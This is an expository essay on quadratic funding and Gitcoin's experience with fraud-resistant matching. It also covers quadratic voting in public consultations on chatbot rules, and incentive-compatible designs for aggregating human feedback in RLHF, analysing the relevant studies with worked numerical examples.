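Quadratic funding is meant for public goods, which donations alone tend to underfund. Suppose 100 neighbours want to improve a park, and spending *F* dollars on it would be worth 2√*F* dollars to each of them. The efficient amount is 10,000 dollars, because at that point one more dollar is worth a cent to each neighbour, or a dollar to all of them together, and any further spending would be worth less than it cost. But a neighbour deciding what to give counts only her own benefit. Once the park has one dollar, another is worth less than a dollar to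 her, so donations stop at one dollar.

The neighbours could instead vote to tax themselves, but a majority may refuse to pay for something that only a few people need, such as the ramps. In *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) looked for a rule that would suit groups of any size and let anyone propose a project. Under their rule, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations.

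| Donations | Project receives | Of which matching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of $100 | $100 | $0 |
| 4 of $25 | $400 | $300 |
| 50 of $2 | $5,000 | $4,900 |
| 100 of $1 | $10,000 | $9,900 |

In ordinary matching schemes, the number of donors doesn't affect the size of the match. New York City, for example, matched small contributions to local election campaigns at six to one. At that rate, a total of 100 dollars is matched with 600 dollars whether one person or a hundred people gave it.

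### Why donors give the efficient amount

Let *c* be one neighbour's donation and *S* the sum of the square roots of everyone's donations, so the park receives *S*². If she gives slightly more, the park's funding rises by *S*/√*c* dollars for each extra dollar, which is the derivative of *S*² with respect to *c*. Let *b* be what the park's last dollar is worth to her. She keeps giving until an extra dollar brings her exactly a dollar of benefit:

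*b* × *S*/√*c* = 1, so *b* = √*c*/*S*

The square roots of the donations add up to *S*, so the donors' values of *b* add up to *S*/*S*, or 1. The park's last dollar is therefore worth one dollar to the group, which is the condition for efficiency. In the example, each neighbour gives one dollar and the park gets $10,000. The last cent each neighbour gives adds a dollar to the park's funding, and that dollar is worth a cent to her.

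The proof assumes that the matching fund is unlimited and that the value of one project doesn't depend on another. It also assumes that each donor is one real person who cares only about her own benefit, and that donors know enough about one another to reach an equilibrium. As with quadratic voting for money, total value is measured in dollars, so Buterin and colleagues assume that society has already dealt with inequality in some other way.

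Each extra dollar must also do less good than the one before. A bridge doesn't meet this condition because half a bridge is useless, so nobody wants to give first. Buterin and colleagues suggest letting donors withdraw their money until a project has enough to go ahead.

Finally, donors must ignore the cost of the match. If the neighbours paid for the match through equal taxes and took this into account, each would give about 25 cents and the park would get about 2,500 dollars. Using a philanthropist's money avoids this problem, but that money is limited.

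### Sharing a limited fund

For a limited fund, Buterin and colleagues propose paying only a fraction *α* of the full match. If a project's donations add up to *D*, it receives

*αS*² + (1 − *α*)*D*

Suppose *α* is 0.1. If the neighbours still gave a dollar each, the park would get 1,090 dollars. But an extra dollar from any of them now adds only about 11 dollars to the park's funding instead of 100, so they give less. In equilibrium each gives about 11 cents and the park gets 119 dollars. That is far more than the one dollar it would get without matching, but only about 1 per cent of the efficient amount.

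Buterin and colleagues argue that a limited fund can still divide its money well. If *α* is the same for every project, all widely supported projects are underfunded to about the same degree, so moving money from one to another would bring little benefit.

The crowdfunding platform Gitcoin has used QF since 2019, mostly to support open-source software and other projects connected with the Ethereum blockchain. Gitcoin collects donations for a set period, calculates each project's full match, and then scales all the matches by the same factor to fit the fund (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025, *Fair Decisions through Plurality*). This amounts to choosing *α* after the donations are in.

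Projects therefore compete for the same money. Suppose the fund has 1,180 dollars, the park has 100 donors of 1 dollar each, and a playground has 20 donors of 5 dollars each. Their full matches would be 9,900 and 1,900 dollars, so *α* is 0.1 and they get 990 and 190 dollars. If another 100 people each give the park 1 dollar, its full match rises to 39,800 dollars, and the playground's share falls to about 54 dollars even though its donations haven't changed.

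### One donor with a hundred accounts

A donor can pose as many people by opening fake accounts, which is easier than finding real donors. If she splits 100 dollars equally among 100 accounts, the project receives the same 9,900 dollars in matching funds as it would if 100 real neighbours gave one dollar each. Splitting a donation among *n* accounts multiplies the project's money by *n*, whereas splitting a fixed budget in quadratic voting multiplies a voter's influence by only √*n*. If the project is her own, she can keep the money.

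A smaller match reduces a fraudster's profit but doesn't remove it. When *α* is 0.1, two accounts are enough to make money, because two donations of 1 dollar bring in 2.20 dollars. Buterin and colleagues calculate that a fraudster needs more than ten accounts, but they leave out the (1 − *α*)*D* part of the formula.

Real people can also collude. If 100 people each give 1,000 dollars to a sham project and share the proceeds, they get back more than ten times what they put in when *α* is 0.1. Buterin and colleagues point out that each member has a reason to cheat the group, since keeping her 1,000 dollars reduces her share by only about 200. That reason disappears if *α* is above a half, because she then loses more than she saves. Donations on a public blockchain also make it easy for the group to check who has paid.

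Miller and colleagues prove that even honest donors cause QF to overspend if they care about one another. If each neighbour valued one friend's enjoyment of the park as much as her own, each would give 4 dollars and the park would get 40,000, four times the efficient amount. When the matching fund is limited, the excess reduces other projects' matches. Miller and colleagues also interviewed eight volunteers who had managed Gitcoin rounds, and six said that QF rewarded the most popular projects too much. Several called it a "popularity contest". One manager thought that some winning teams were better at marketing than at building, though another said that projects that failed to deliver lost support over time.

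### Matching agreement between different groups

Most of the remedies start by rewriting the formula as a sum over pairs of donors. Each pair adds 2√(*ab*) to the full match, where *a* and *b* are the two donations. The hundred neighbours form 4,950 pairs, and each pair adds 2 dollars.

*Pairwise-bounded matching*, which Buterin proposed in 2019, reduces the match for any two donors who often support the same projects, so that no pair can attract more than a fixed sum. This limits what a small ring of accounts can take, but a fraudster can raise that limit by adding accounts, because each new account forms more pairs.

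Miller and colleagues designed a stronger discount for Gitcoin, *Connection-Oriented Quadratic Funding*, also known as cluster matching. It pairs groups instead of individuals. For any two groups, let *A* be the total that members of only the first group gave to the project, and *B* the total from members of only the second. Donors can belong to several groups, so the formula multiplies each donation by the strength of the donor's membership. The match before scaling is

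the sum over every pair of groups of 2√(*A* × *B*)

A project therefore needs support from people who don't all belong to the same groups. If each donor were in a separate group, the method would be the same as ordinary quadratic funding.

Gitcoin knew little about its donors, so it treated everyone who gave to the same project as a group. A donor belongs to each group in proportion to the share of her donations that went to that project. All the park's donors belong to the park's group, so its match depends entirely on what else they support. Suppose half of the hundred neighbours also give a dollar to a library and the other half to a food bank. Each donation to the park then counts for half, so *A* and *B* are both 25 and the match before scaling is 50. Doubling the number of donors with the same habits would double the match, whereas under ordinary QF it would roughly quadruple the match.

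If the neighbours give only to their park, the match is zero. This stops a fraudster from getting matching funds through 100 accounts that support only her project, but it also denies a match to honest neighbours who care only about their park. The match is also zero if all hundred neighbours give only to the park and the library. One round manager complained that people who independently reach the same conclusions about which projects are good "start getting penalized".

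A fraudster who knows the formula can do much better than these neighbours. Suppose the round has 100 other projects. She can have each of her accounts give 50 cents to her own project and 50 cents to one of the others, using a different one for each account. Her match before scaling is then 2,475, a quarter of what ordinary QF would have given her but about 50 times as much as the neighbours who also supported the library or the food bank got. Cluster matching stops careless fraud but only reduces the gain from this kind, so it still needs a way to keep false accounts out.

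All eight managers nevertheless thought the new formula distributed money better than QF, though half worried that it gave people less reason to take part, because a small donation no longer reliably attracted a large match. Of the 38 rounds held between the formula's introduction in late 2023 and the study, 32 used it, alone or blended with QF, and distributed about $4 million. In simulations with 25 donors in five groups, it produced at least as much total benefit as QF. These findings come from the formula's designers. The simulations had one project and potentially unlimited matching, so they don't test how well the formula divides a limited fund.

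### Who got the money

Gitcoin's first round, in 2019, had 200 contributors and distributed 38,000 dollars, and its fifteenth distributed 4.4 million dollars, according to *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*. Gitcoin (2026) reported a total of more than 60 million dollars for its grants programme by June 2026.

The donation platform Giveth ran two rounds for Gitcoin in October 2025. The larger one, for software developers' tools, had a matching fund of 200,000 dollars. Gitcoin reports that 1,028 donors made 2,361 donations to 55 projects, worth 29,739 dollars. Each dollar donated therefore attracted nearly 7 dollars of matching on average, so a successful fraud could earn several times the amount donated.

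Giveth's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025) describes the safeguards. A donation counted towards the match only if it was worth more than a dollar and the donor had a high enough identity score from Gitcoin Passport. Giveth then applied cluster matching and capped each project's match at 10,000 dollars. Its staff also looked for false donors who had passed the checks, but left the results unchanged because excluding those donors made no practical difference after cluster matching.

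Ten projects reached the cap, including Human Passport, an identity service with 604 donors, and DeVouch, which had about 29. If Giveth had counted each donation as one vote and divided the fund in proportion, Human Passport would have received about 51,000 dollars and DeVouch about 2,500. Much of the difference between these amounts and the actual payouts is due to the cap and the discount for similar donors. Ordinary QF would have favoured Human Passport even more strongly than one vote per donation would, unless DeVouch's donors gave far larger sums.

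The safeguards reduced the matching funds that went to a project called Recon. Its co-founder complained that it ranked 5th by money donated and 13th by number of donors, but only 28th by matching funds. Giveth replied that only nine of its donations, worth about $150, had been eligible for matching. Four of the nine came from people who had supported no other project, so they counted for very little. Nobody accused these donors of fraud. Projects that bring in new supporters are especially likely to have this problem, because newcomers may have neither a Passport score nor a second project they want to support.

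### What Gitcoin and others use now

By late 2025 QF was a small part of Gitcoin's programme. Gitcoin's October round distributed over 1.8 million dollars, but only 300,000 dollars of matching went through the two QF rounds. *Announcing* (2025), published by Gitcoin, says that QF still worked but "isn't a one-size-fits-all solution". Other parts of the programme paid for work already done or used prediction markets to help decide which software to fund.

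In early 2026 Gitcoin's chief of staff, Mathilda DV.eth (2026), proposed in *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative* that smaller campaigns replace the large general rounds. The campaigns would fund selected applicants, tie payments to milestones and bring in partners to match Gitcoin's money. She argued that continuing with a general programme could mean "a drift toward irrelevance". Her first-quarter report confirmed that Gitcoin was ending the grants programme.

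The formula was only part of the reason for these decisions. The Block's *Ethereum public goods funding protocol Gitcoin winding down its software division* (2025) reported that Gitcoin had closed its main software unit in April 2025, largely because it wasn't profitable. Notes from Gitcoin's 2026 strategy discussions, *Transition Stewards Meetings*, cite weak demand for public goods funding and the lack of a lasting source of income. Gitcoin's founder also regretted only giving money away. In a year-end update, Gitcoin (2025) estimated that investing in the most successful projects could have returned 100 to 300 times the money.

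The plan changed again in July 2026, when the organisation's members approved a budget for an app that steers people towards local shops, events and volunteering. Gitcoin (2026) said it would keep using tools such as QF, but for people outside the blockchain world. It still had about 10.2 million dollars for matching and planned an October funding round in the app's first test community.

Other organisations still use QF for blockchain projects. In spring 2026, Giveth ran a round for Ethereum security with a matching fund of 637 ether, Ethereum's currency, according to EtherWorld's *Ethereum Security QF Round Closes With Record 637 ETH Matching Pool* (2026).

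The Tor Project, which makes software for browsing the internet anonymously, uses the QF formula in its 2026 campaign for internet freedom to divide a matching fund among ten projects (*Pool Splits across all 10 projects*). TechRadar's *Forget big donors* reports that the campaign raised more than $200,000. But it took contributions in cryptocurrency, so its success is weak evidence of how QF would work in a town where most people have never used a blockchain.

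## Could such votes help decide how AI systems behave?

Companies that make chatbots have to decide how the chatbots should behave where people disagree, such as whether to offer political opinions or describe strangers in a photograph. Some companies have asked the public. In the main consultations, people could say which behaviour they preferred, but they were not given a limited budget to show how much they cared.

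### What developers have asked

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, trains its models with a *constitution*, a list of principles that a model uses to judge possible answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked the public to help write one. They recruited 1,002 American adults and used Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote on one another's. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes of "agree", "disagree" or "pass".

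The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and rules they could not train a model to follow, which left 275 statements. They then sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions and scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' estimated rates of agreement. For example, if 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agreed, the statement scored 0.72. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score among the chosen statements was about 0.723.

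Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the company's own. The first model showed less social bias and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, though Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely it followed its principles.

Multiplying the rates protects a large group from a larger one, because a statement that either group rejects gets a low score. But it doesn't account for how strongly people feel. Someone who finds a rule slightly annoying and someone who could no longer use the chatbot because of it both click "disagree" once. If the people a rule would harm make up 1 per cent of each group, their votes lower its score by at most about 0.02.

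OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced ten grants of 100,000 dollars in *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) for experiments in setting rules for AI democratically. One team ran into Dahl's intensity problem. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), every session the team held included a few people who felt strongly that it was wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, and majority voting produced rules that they strongly disagreed with.

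OpenAI later ran its own consultation, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 chatbot requests. OpenAI compared their rankings with its *Model Spec*, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. When a model ranked the same answers by applying the document, it agreed with the participants about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the rankings suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest.

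A ranking shows that a person prefers one answer to another, but not by how much. The participants also scored lists of criteria for good answers, but giving one criterion a high score didn't limit the scores they could give the others. OpenAI acknowledges that people judged each behaviour in isolation, without weighing one principle against another.

### What was still in use in 2026

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says the company is still investing in this kind of consultation. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a broad group of staff approves the final version. The public's answers are therefore advisory, like the Colorado legislators' ranking of bills.

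*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI and blockchains, concluded in August that developers had explored community control over the values of AI models but had not put it into practice. It found little sign that companies had strong incentives to give up control. The public has had some influence, since OpenAI adopted changes after its 2025 consultation, but a company that can choose which results to accept still has control. Even a promise to obey a vote would be hard to check because, according to the survey, methods for proving how a developer trained a model fall far short of what the most advanced models would require.

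### What a budget of credits would change

Suppose a developer consults 100 people, 12 of whom are blind, on three choices between competing principles for a chatbot. Each person approves one principle in each pair. Each also gets 100 voice credits to spend across the three choices, and casting n votes on a choice uses n² credits.

The blind participants use the chatbot to find out what is in their photos. Each uses 99 credits to cast 9 votes for describing the people in a picture and 3 votes on each of the other questions. The sighted participants would slightly prefer the chatbot not to describe strangers. Each casts 1 vote against describing them and 7 votes on each of the other questions, which also uses 99 credits.

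| Competing principles | Approvals | Votes bought with credits |
|---|---|---|
| Describe people in photos / refuse to | 12 / 88 | 108 / 88 |
| Answer medical questions directly / refer users to a doctor | 60 / 40 | 392 / 260 |
| Keep answers short / explain at length | 51 / 49 | 337 / 315 |

Only the first result changes. When approvals are counted, the chatbot refuses to describe people. Anthropic's method would not have helped the blind participants either. If they made up 12 per cent of both opinion groups, the principle of refusing would score 0.88 × 0.88, or 0.77, high enough to enter the public constitution. With credits, the blind participants get their descriptions but have less say on the other two questions.

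The best case for using credits in such consultations is that some rules matter a great deal to a few people and hardly at all to everyone else, and that a budget makes people choose between principles when they would otherwise endorse them all. Credits might also have helped the people who opposed restrictions on AI assistants. It is less clear whether those people should have won, because someone can feel strongly about what chatbots may tell others without having much at stake.

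A few voters could also have reversed the result in the example. If seven of the 88 sighted participants had expected a close vote and each bought 4 votes against descriptions instead of 1, refusal would have won by 109 to 108. Each would have given up only one vote on each of the other questions.

An equal budget of credits also can't show how much more some people depend on the chatbot than others do. If the blind participants needed the chatbot for medical questions as much as for their photos, they would have to split their credits between the two and could lose on both.

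### The one direct test

One of OpenAI's ten grants went to Inclusive.AI, an online platform where people discuss how a model should behave and then vote with tokens. Sharma, Potter and colleagues used it in *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2024) to compare quadratic voting with *weighted voting*, in which each token counts as one vote. They recruited 114 Americans who already used generative AI and paid them $30 each. The participants read an AI model's description of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate, discussed it with a chatbot and then with each other, and had 48 hours to vote on how such descriptions should change.

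Sharma and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups, two using quadratic voting and two using weighted voting. Under each method, members of one group held equal numbers of tokens, while in the other a fifth of the members held 80 per cent of the tokens, to imitate the influence of early adopters. The table shows how participants divided their tokens on average, in per cent.

| Group | People | Keep the current model | Give more specific facts | Add a way for users to give feedback | Analyse the speakers' emotions |
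|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 29 | 8 | 43 | 15 | 26 |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 30 | 12 | 33 | 22 | 31 |
| Weighted, equal | 27 | 12 | 39 | 19 | 29 |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 28 | 14 | 40 | 19 | 24 |

"More specific facts" came first in all four groups, so there is no sign that the voting method changed the favourite. In one group it led by only 2 points, which means little among 30 people.

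Sharma and colleagues say that the members with extra tokens influenced the outcome and narrowed the gap between user feedback and the analysis of emotions. But these averages weight all participants equally, regardless of how many tokens they had, so they can't show the effect of the extra tokens. Republicans seemed to favour user feedback more than Democrats did, and more facts less, but neither difference was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

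The main results concern what people thought of the process. Average satisfaction ranged from 3.89 out of 5 with quadratic votes and equal tokens to 4.17 with quadratic votes and unequal tokens. But in a regression on whether people trusted the process not to produce unexpected outcomes, quadratic voting added 0.48 points and equal tokens added 0.40. When the regression included an interaction between the two features, having both added a further 1.15 points, so either one alone may have achieved little. Equal tokens also raised people's sense of political equality by 0.81 points.

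The last result is the least surprising, since people who all have the same number of tokens have good reason to feel equal. The other results need to be tested in a larger study, because the researchers asked more than twenty questions about the process, and with so many comparisons between groups of 27 to 30 people, some differences are likely to arise by chance.

Even if quadratic voting seems fairer, it may not lead to better decisions. To test that, the researchers would have had to produce all four kinds of description and find out which served viewers best. They also had no group that used one vote per person, so the experiment can't support their claim that quadratic voting gave marginalised participants more influence than that system would have.

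The ballot was also a poor test of how strongly people felt. It covered a single decision, so nobody could save tokens for a subject they cared about more. In the groups with equal tokens, a person who never watched debates had as much say as one who watched them all.

The vote did not change any model. Sharma and colleagues left that for future work, and suggested adding a chatbot button that would let users challenge an answer and vote on improvements. Some participants doubted that developers would act on the results.

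### Who votes and who writes the principles

Anthropic consulted only American adults and screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. OpenAI's participants had to be able to read English. These restrictions matter more when votes reflect strength of preference, because a small group that cares a great deal can change the result, but only if its members take part. A sample of 1,000 people chosen to match the population would include only a few members of any rare group and might miss some groups altogether.

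A rule may affect people who don't use the chatbot, such as the strangers in the example, who have a stake in whether a chatbot describes their photos. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting everyone affected as a stakeholder and suggests that some groups might get more weight than others. A council of citizens advised by experts could set the weights. This resembles Brighouse and Fleurbaey's proposal to match power to stakes and has the same difficulty, because the council would have to decide whether being described to a stranger is a serious harm.

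Someone also has to write the options people vote on. Sharma and colleagues drew up their four options from a pilot study, and OpenAI chose the requests and supplied the answers that people ranked. Anthropic's participants wrote most of their own statements, but the researchers supplied the first 21, chose which to remove and merged similar ones by hand.

Under quadratic voting, merging statements of the same idea after the vote would distort the result, because voters who split their credits among several versions get more votes for the idea, just as they would by splitting credits among several accounts. A group could double its influence by submitting its favourite principle in four different wordings, unless the organisers noticed the duplicates before voting began.

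Voters may also misjudge what a principle would do. A voter might spend most of her credits on a rule that makes a chatbot tell every unhappy user to call a helpline, because she expects this to save lives. If it drives people away instead, her votes measure how much she cares about saving lives but support the wrong rule.

In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this by having the public vote on aims and leaving the rules to experts. They consulted about 600 Americans and seven mental health experts on how chatbots should answer questions about mental health. The final sets of aims had 96 to 98 per cent public support. The votes did not record how strongly people supported an aim, although Konya and colleagues suggest that researchers could also ask how much time people would give to it.

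When almost everybody supports every aim, further approval votes won't reveal much. People are more likely to disagree about what to do when two aims conflict, for example when respecting a user's privacy makes it harder to get her help. Credits might be more useful for deciding what to do in these conflicts than for choosing the aims.

### Automated participants

An open online vote on AI rules would be a target for automated accounts. One person could use a language model to run hundreds of them, each with its own opinions and writing style. If every account received its own credits, each would have as much influence as a real voter. The accounts could also fill the list of proposed principles with variations on a single idea.

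Anthropic reduced this risk by recruiting through a survey company, although a paid participant could still ask a chatbot to fill in her answers. Allen and colleagues describe the existing methods of excluding false identities as imperfect, and note that systems for proving identity could also help to tell people from AI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded one such system, World (formerly Worldcoin). If World checked the voters in a consultation on OpenAI's models, Altman would have an interest in both the rules and the electoral roll.

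Some automated votes might be legitimate. A busy person could ask an AI assistant to spend her credits, or a city could let AI models represent people who would otherwise not vote. Pournaras reports that in such scenarios, a vote budget combined with equal shares, the method used in Aarau, withstands the biases and inconsistencies of AI models better than majority voting does. But in a vote on how chatbots should behave, the company whose rules are on the ballot might have made the assistant. A slight bias towards that company's preferred answers could then affect thousands of votes.

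### What to leave off the ballot

Many disagreements don't need a vote, because users can choose for themselves. Someone who wants short answers can ask for them without affecting anyone who likes long ones. The Model Spec treats things like tone and style as defaults that users can change. A vote could still set the defaults, which matter because many people never change them. But losing such a vote would be only a minor inconvenience.

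Votes matter more when one user's choice affects somebody else. A setting would let blind users turn on descriptions of people in photos, but those people might still object.

Other questions are too serious to leave to a vote. A group that cared enough could spend all its credits voting to make a chatbot insult a religious minority or help people find a former partner's address. As with the ban on drinking at home, neither majority rule nor counting strength of preference would reliably prevent this. Developers already set limits. OpenAI asked its grant teams to work "within the bounds defined by the law", and wrote of the later consultation that it was less likely to adopt changes to the highest-ranking rules. These limits seem necessary, but they let the company decide which questions the public may vote on.

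### Choosing a whole constitution

Bachmann and colleagues propose treating the choice of a constitution as an election with several winners, in which the principles are the candidates. Researchers have studied such elections for years and know which methods represent groups fairly. Bachmann and colleagues point out that Anthropic's method did not guarantee fair representation.

Suppose 100 people are choosing ten principles. Seventy of them support one set of ten, the other thirty support a different ten, and nobody supports any principle from the other set. If the ten principles with the most approvals win, the seventy get all of theirs. If Polis identified the two sides as its opinion groups, every principle would score zero, because one of the groups would reject it completely. Under equal shares, each person controls a tenth of a principle, so the seventy can choose seven principles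 and the thirty can choose three.

This protects the minority in proportion to its size, regardless of how much its members care. Bachmann and colleagues say that a system for sharing influence over a series of decisions should ideally also consider intensity, so that it can prioritize people a decision particularly affects. They have not proposed or tested a specific rule for doing this.

Giving each side a fair share of the principles may also produce a constitution that doesn't work. A parliament can include parties that disagree, but a chatbot given a photo must either describe the people in it or refuse. If one side's seven principles include refusing and the other side's three include describing, the developer still has to decide which principle takes priority.

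Even principles that don't contradict each other can interact. A participant might want the chatbot to describe people in photos only if it never names them. If she spends her credits supporting descriptions and the ban on naming people fails, she has helped bring about the result she most wanted to avoid. OpenAI admits that its consultation did not capture how principles interact, and Konya and colleagues assumed that each rule works independently of the others. People could avoid the problem by voting on complete constitutions, but just ten yes-or-no questions would produce 1,024 options.

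## Can AI training discourage exaggerated feedback?

Chatbots also learn from people who compare answers instead of voting on principles. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a rater reads a question and two possible answers and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to build a *reward model*, a program that scores answers, and then tunes the chatbot to write answers that score well. A penalty usually keeps the chatbot close to the model it started as. If raters want different things from the chatbot and understand how the developer combines their choices, they have the same reason to exaggerate as voters do.

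### What comparisons reveal

Like a ranking, a single choice between two answers doesn't record how much the rater cares. To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume that people choose more consistently when they care more. If answer A scores *g* points more than answer B, the standard formula is

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*g*</sup>)

A gap of 1 point corresponds to choosing A 73 per cent of the time, and a gap of 2 points to 88 per cent. But how consistently people choose may not show how much they care, because someone may choose decisively while barely caring, or waver because they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two sets of ratings in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

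Comparisons also can't show how much one question matters relative to another. Suppose one chatbot gives better answers about medicines and another writes better poems. A nurse and a poet could agree on which answer is better for every question and still prefer different chatbots. Their comparisons would be identical, so no method could use them to give each person the chatbot she prefers. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) uses a proof of this kind to argue that developers should collect cardinal feedback.

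Developers commonly pool everyone's choices without recording who made them. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show that a chatbot trained on pooled choices can serve people as well, on average, as one that picks a rater at random for each question and copies her choice. This result assumes that people face the same mix of questions in training and in use, and that their preferences depend additively on known features of the answers.

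Suppose 12 of 100 raters are blind and always choose descriptions of people in photos, while the other 88 slightly prefer refusal and choose it 60 per cent of the time. The chatbot then gives descriptions 47 per cent of the time. If the 88 choose refusal every time, as if they felt strongly, descriptions fall to 12 per cent.

### Two ways to exaggerate

Numerical ratings are even easier to manipulate. Suppose two groups of equal size rate how cautious an answer should be, from 0 to 10, and the developer averages the ratings. The cautious group wants 6 and the relaxed group wants 2, so honest ratings average 4. If the cautious group reports 10, the average rises to 6, which is what it wants. If the relaxed group then reports 0, the average falls to 5, and neither group can move it any closer to what it wants. The cautious group has still gained, but only because it could exaggerate by 4 points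 and the relaxed group by only 2.

Raters can exaggerate in comparisons by lying about answers they don't expect to win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites research showing that pooled training in effect uses the *Borda count*, which ranks answers by how many comparisons they win. Suppose five raters compare every pair of three answers. Three of them prefer A to B and B to C, while the other two prefer B to C and C to A. B wins 7 comparisons, A wins 6 and C wins 2, so B comes first. If A's three supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B wins only 4 comparisons and A comes first.

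Raters wouldn't gain from this lie in the model that Wojtowicz and colleagues study, as long as raters are always consistent, because the chatbot in that model chooses between two answers at random, with probabilities that depend on the answers' scores. Raters do gain from it when tuning pushes the chatbot towards the single answer with the highest score.

### Charging groups for their influence

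*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of using VCG payments in this setting. It describes a hypothetical company that tunes one language model for several groups, such as hospitals in the same city. Each group reports its size and its own reward model. The company then looks for the language model that maximizes the groups' total value minus the penalty for drift.

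To see how the payments work, suppose that each of the two groups that disagree about caution has a loss, in dollars, equal to the square of the distance between the chatbot's caution and the level the group wants. The starting model has a caution of 4, and the penalty for drift is the square of the distance from 4. If both groups are honest, the company minimises the sum of the two losses and the penalty by choosing 4, the average of the levels the groups want (6 and 2) and the starting level (4).

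To find the cautious group's payment, the company works out what it would have chosen without that group, which is 3, halfway between 2 and 4. At 3, the relaxed group's loss and the penalty add up to 2 dollars. At the actual choice of 4, they add up to 4 dollars, so the cautious group pays the difference, 2 dollars.

| Cautious group reports | Chatbot's caution | Group's loss | Payment | Loss plus payment |
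|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 6 (honest) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 9 |

Sun and colleagues prove that, under these payments, a group always does best by honestly reporting both its reward model and its size. The reason is the same as under the pivot mechanism, with the penalty for drift treated like another voter's loss. Without payments, a group that places some value on every answer, but not the same value on all of them, can always gain by understating how much it likes its least favourite answer.

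The company's estimates will contain errors, so a group could still gain by lying. If each person's favourite answer is worth at most 1 to her and the scores are off by at most 0.01, a group of 50 can gain no more than 1 in total. The extra computation is a bigger obstacle, because the company has to train another model without each group to set that group's payment. Ten groups would require ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest stopping the extra runs early, which keeps honesty optimal but could make some payments negative, or using versions of the main model saved during training, which gives up the strict guarantee.

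The researchers tested the payments on Llama-2 7B, a small language model from Meta. In the first test, a group that wanted harmless answers shared the model with a group that wanted funny ones. In the second test, one group cared about the quality of summaries and the other about their accuracy. A group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or exaggerating how much it disagreed with the other group, but its payment rose by more than it gained, so honesty was best in every case. No people took part, so the tests can't show whether real groups would recognise this.

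The method also captures less about strength of preference than it seems to, because Sun and colleagues scale each person's scores to the same total, much like an equal budget of votes, or to the same maximum, much like a rating scale. A hospital can report that it cares more about accuracy than about tone, but not that the model matters more to each of its doctors than to doctors elsewhere.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) reach a similar result in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. Their raters divide 100 per cent among the answers instead of picking one, for example 70 per cent for a short answer and 30 for a long one. Each rater wants the combined percentages to be close to her own. Park and colleagues design charges so that each rater does best by reporting her percentages honestly, and prove that their way of combining the percentages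 maximises total welfare.

### Payments based on comparisons

Few people could write down a reward model or put a dollar value on every answer. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates VCG payments from comparisons. A planner picks the most informative pairs of outcomes, asks each person to choose between them, and estimates her costs from her answers alone. The planner then chooses the outcome with the lowest total cost and pays people according to the VCG formula.

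The most anyone can gain by lying is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the comparisons roughly halves it. This holds with high probability, provided that costs are a weighted sum of known features and honest choices follow the standard formula.

Landolt and colleagues tested the method in a simulated electricity market, not on a language model. A planner compensated households for changing how much they heated or cooled their rooms, and each household answered 1,000 comparisons. When the planner paid households their estimated costs, a household could gain up to 22 cents by answering as if its costs were higher than they were. Under VCG payments, the largest gain from any of the lies tested was 3 cents.

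A thousand questions is a lot to ask of a household. Anyone using the method must also assume they know how erratic each person's choices are. Otherwise they couldn't distinguish a household with high costs from one that answers consistently.

### Honest feedback without payments

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) consider what is possible without payments. They first show how easily a rater can manipulate existing methods. Suppose one rater cares only about usefulness and another only about friendliness. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 for usefulness and 0 for friendliness. If both raters are honest, A wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike friendliness as much as she likes usefulness, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins, which gives her an answer she values at 0.75 instead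 of 0.5.

The damage can be much greater. A rater who slightly prefers a bad answer can pretend to love a quality that the bad answer has in abundance but nobody cares about. In the worst case, one rater destroys almost all the value the model could have had for everyone else.

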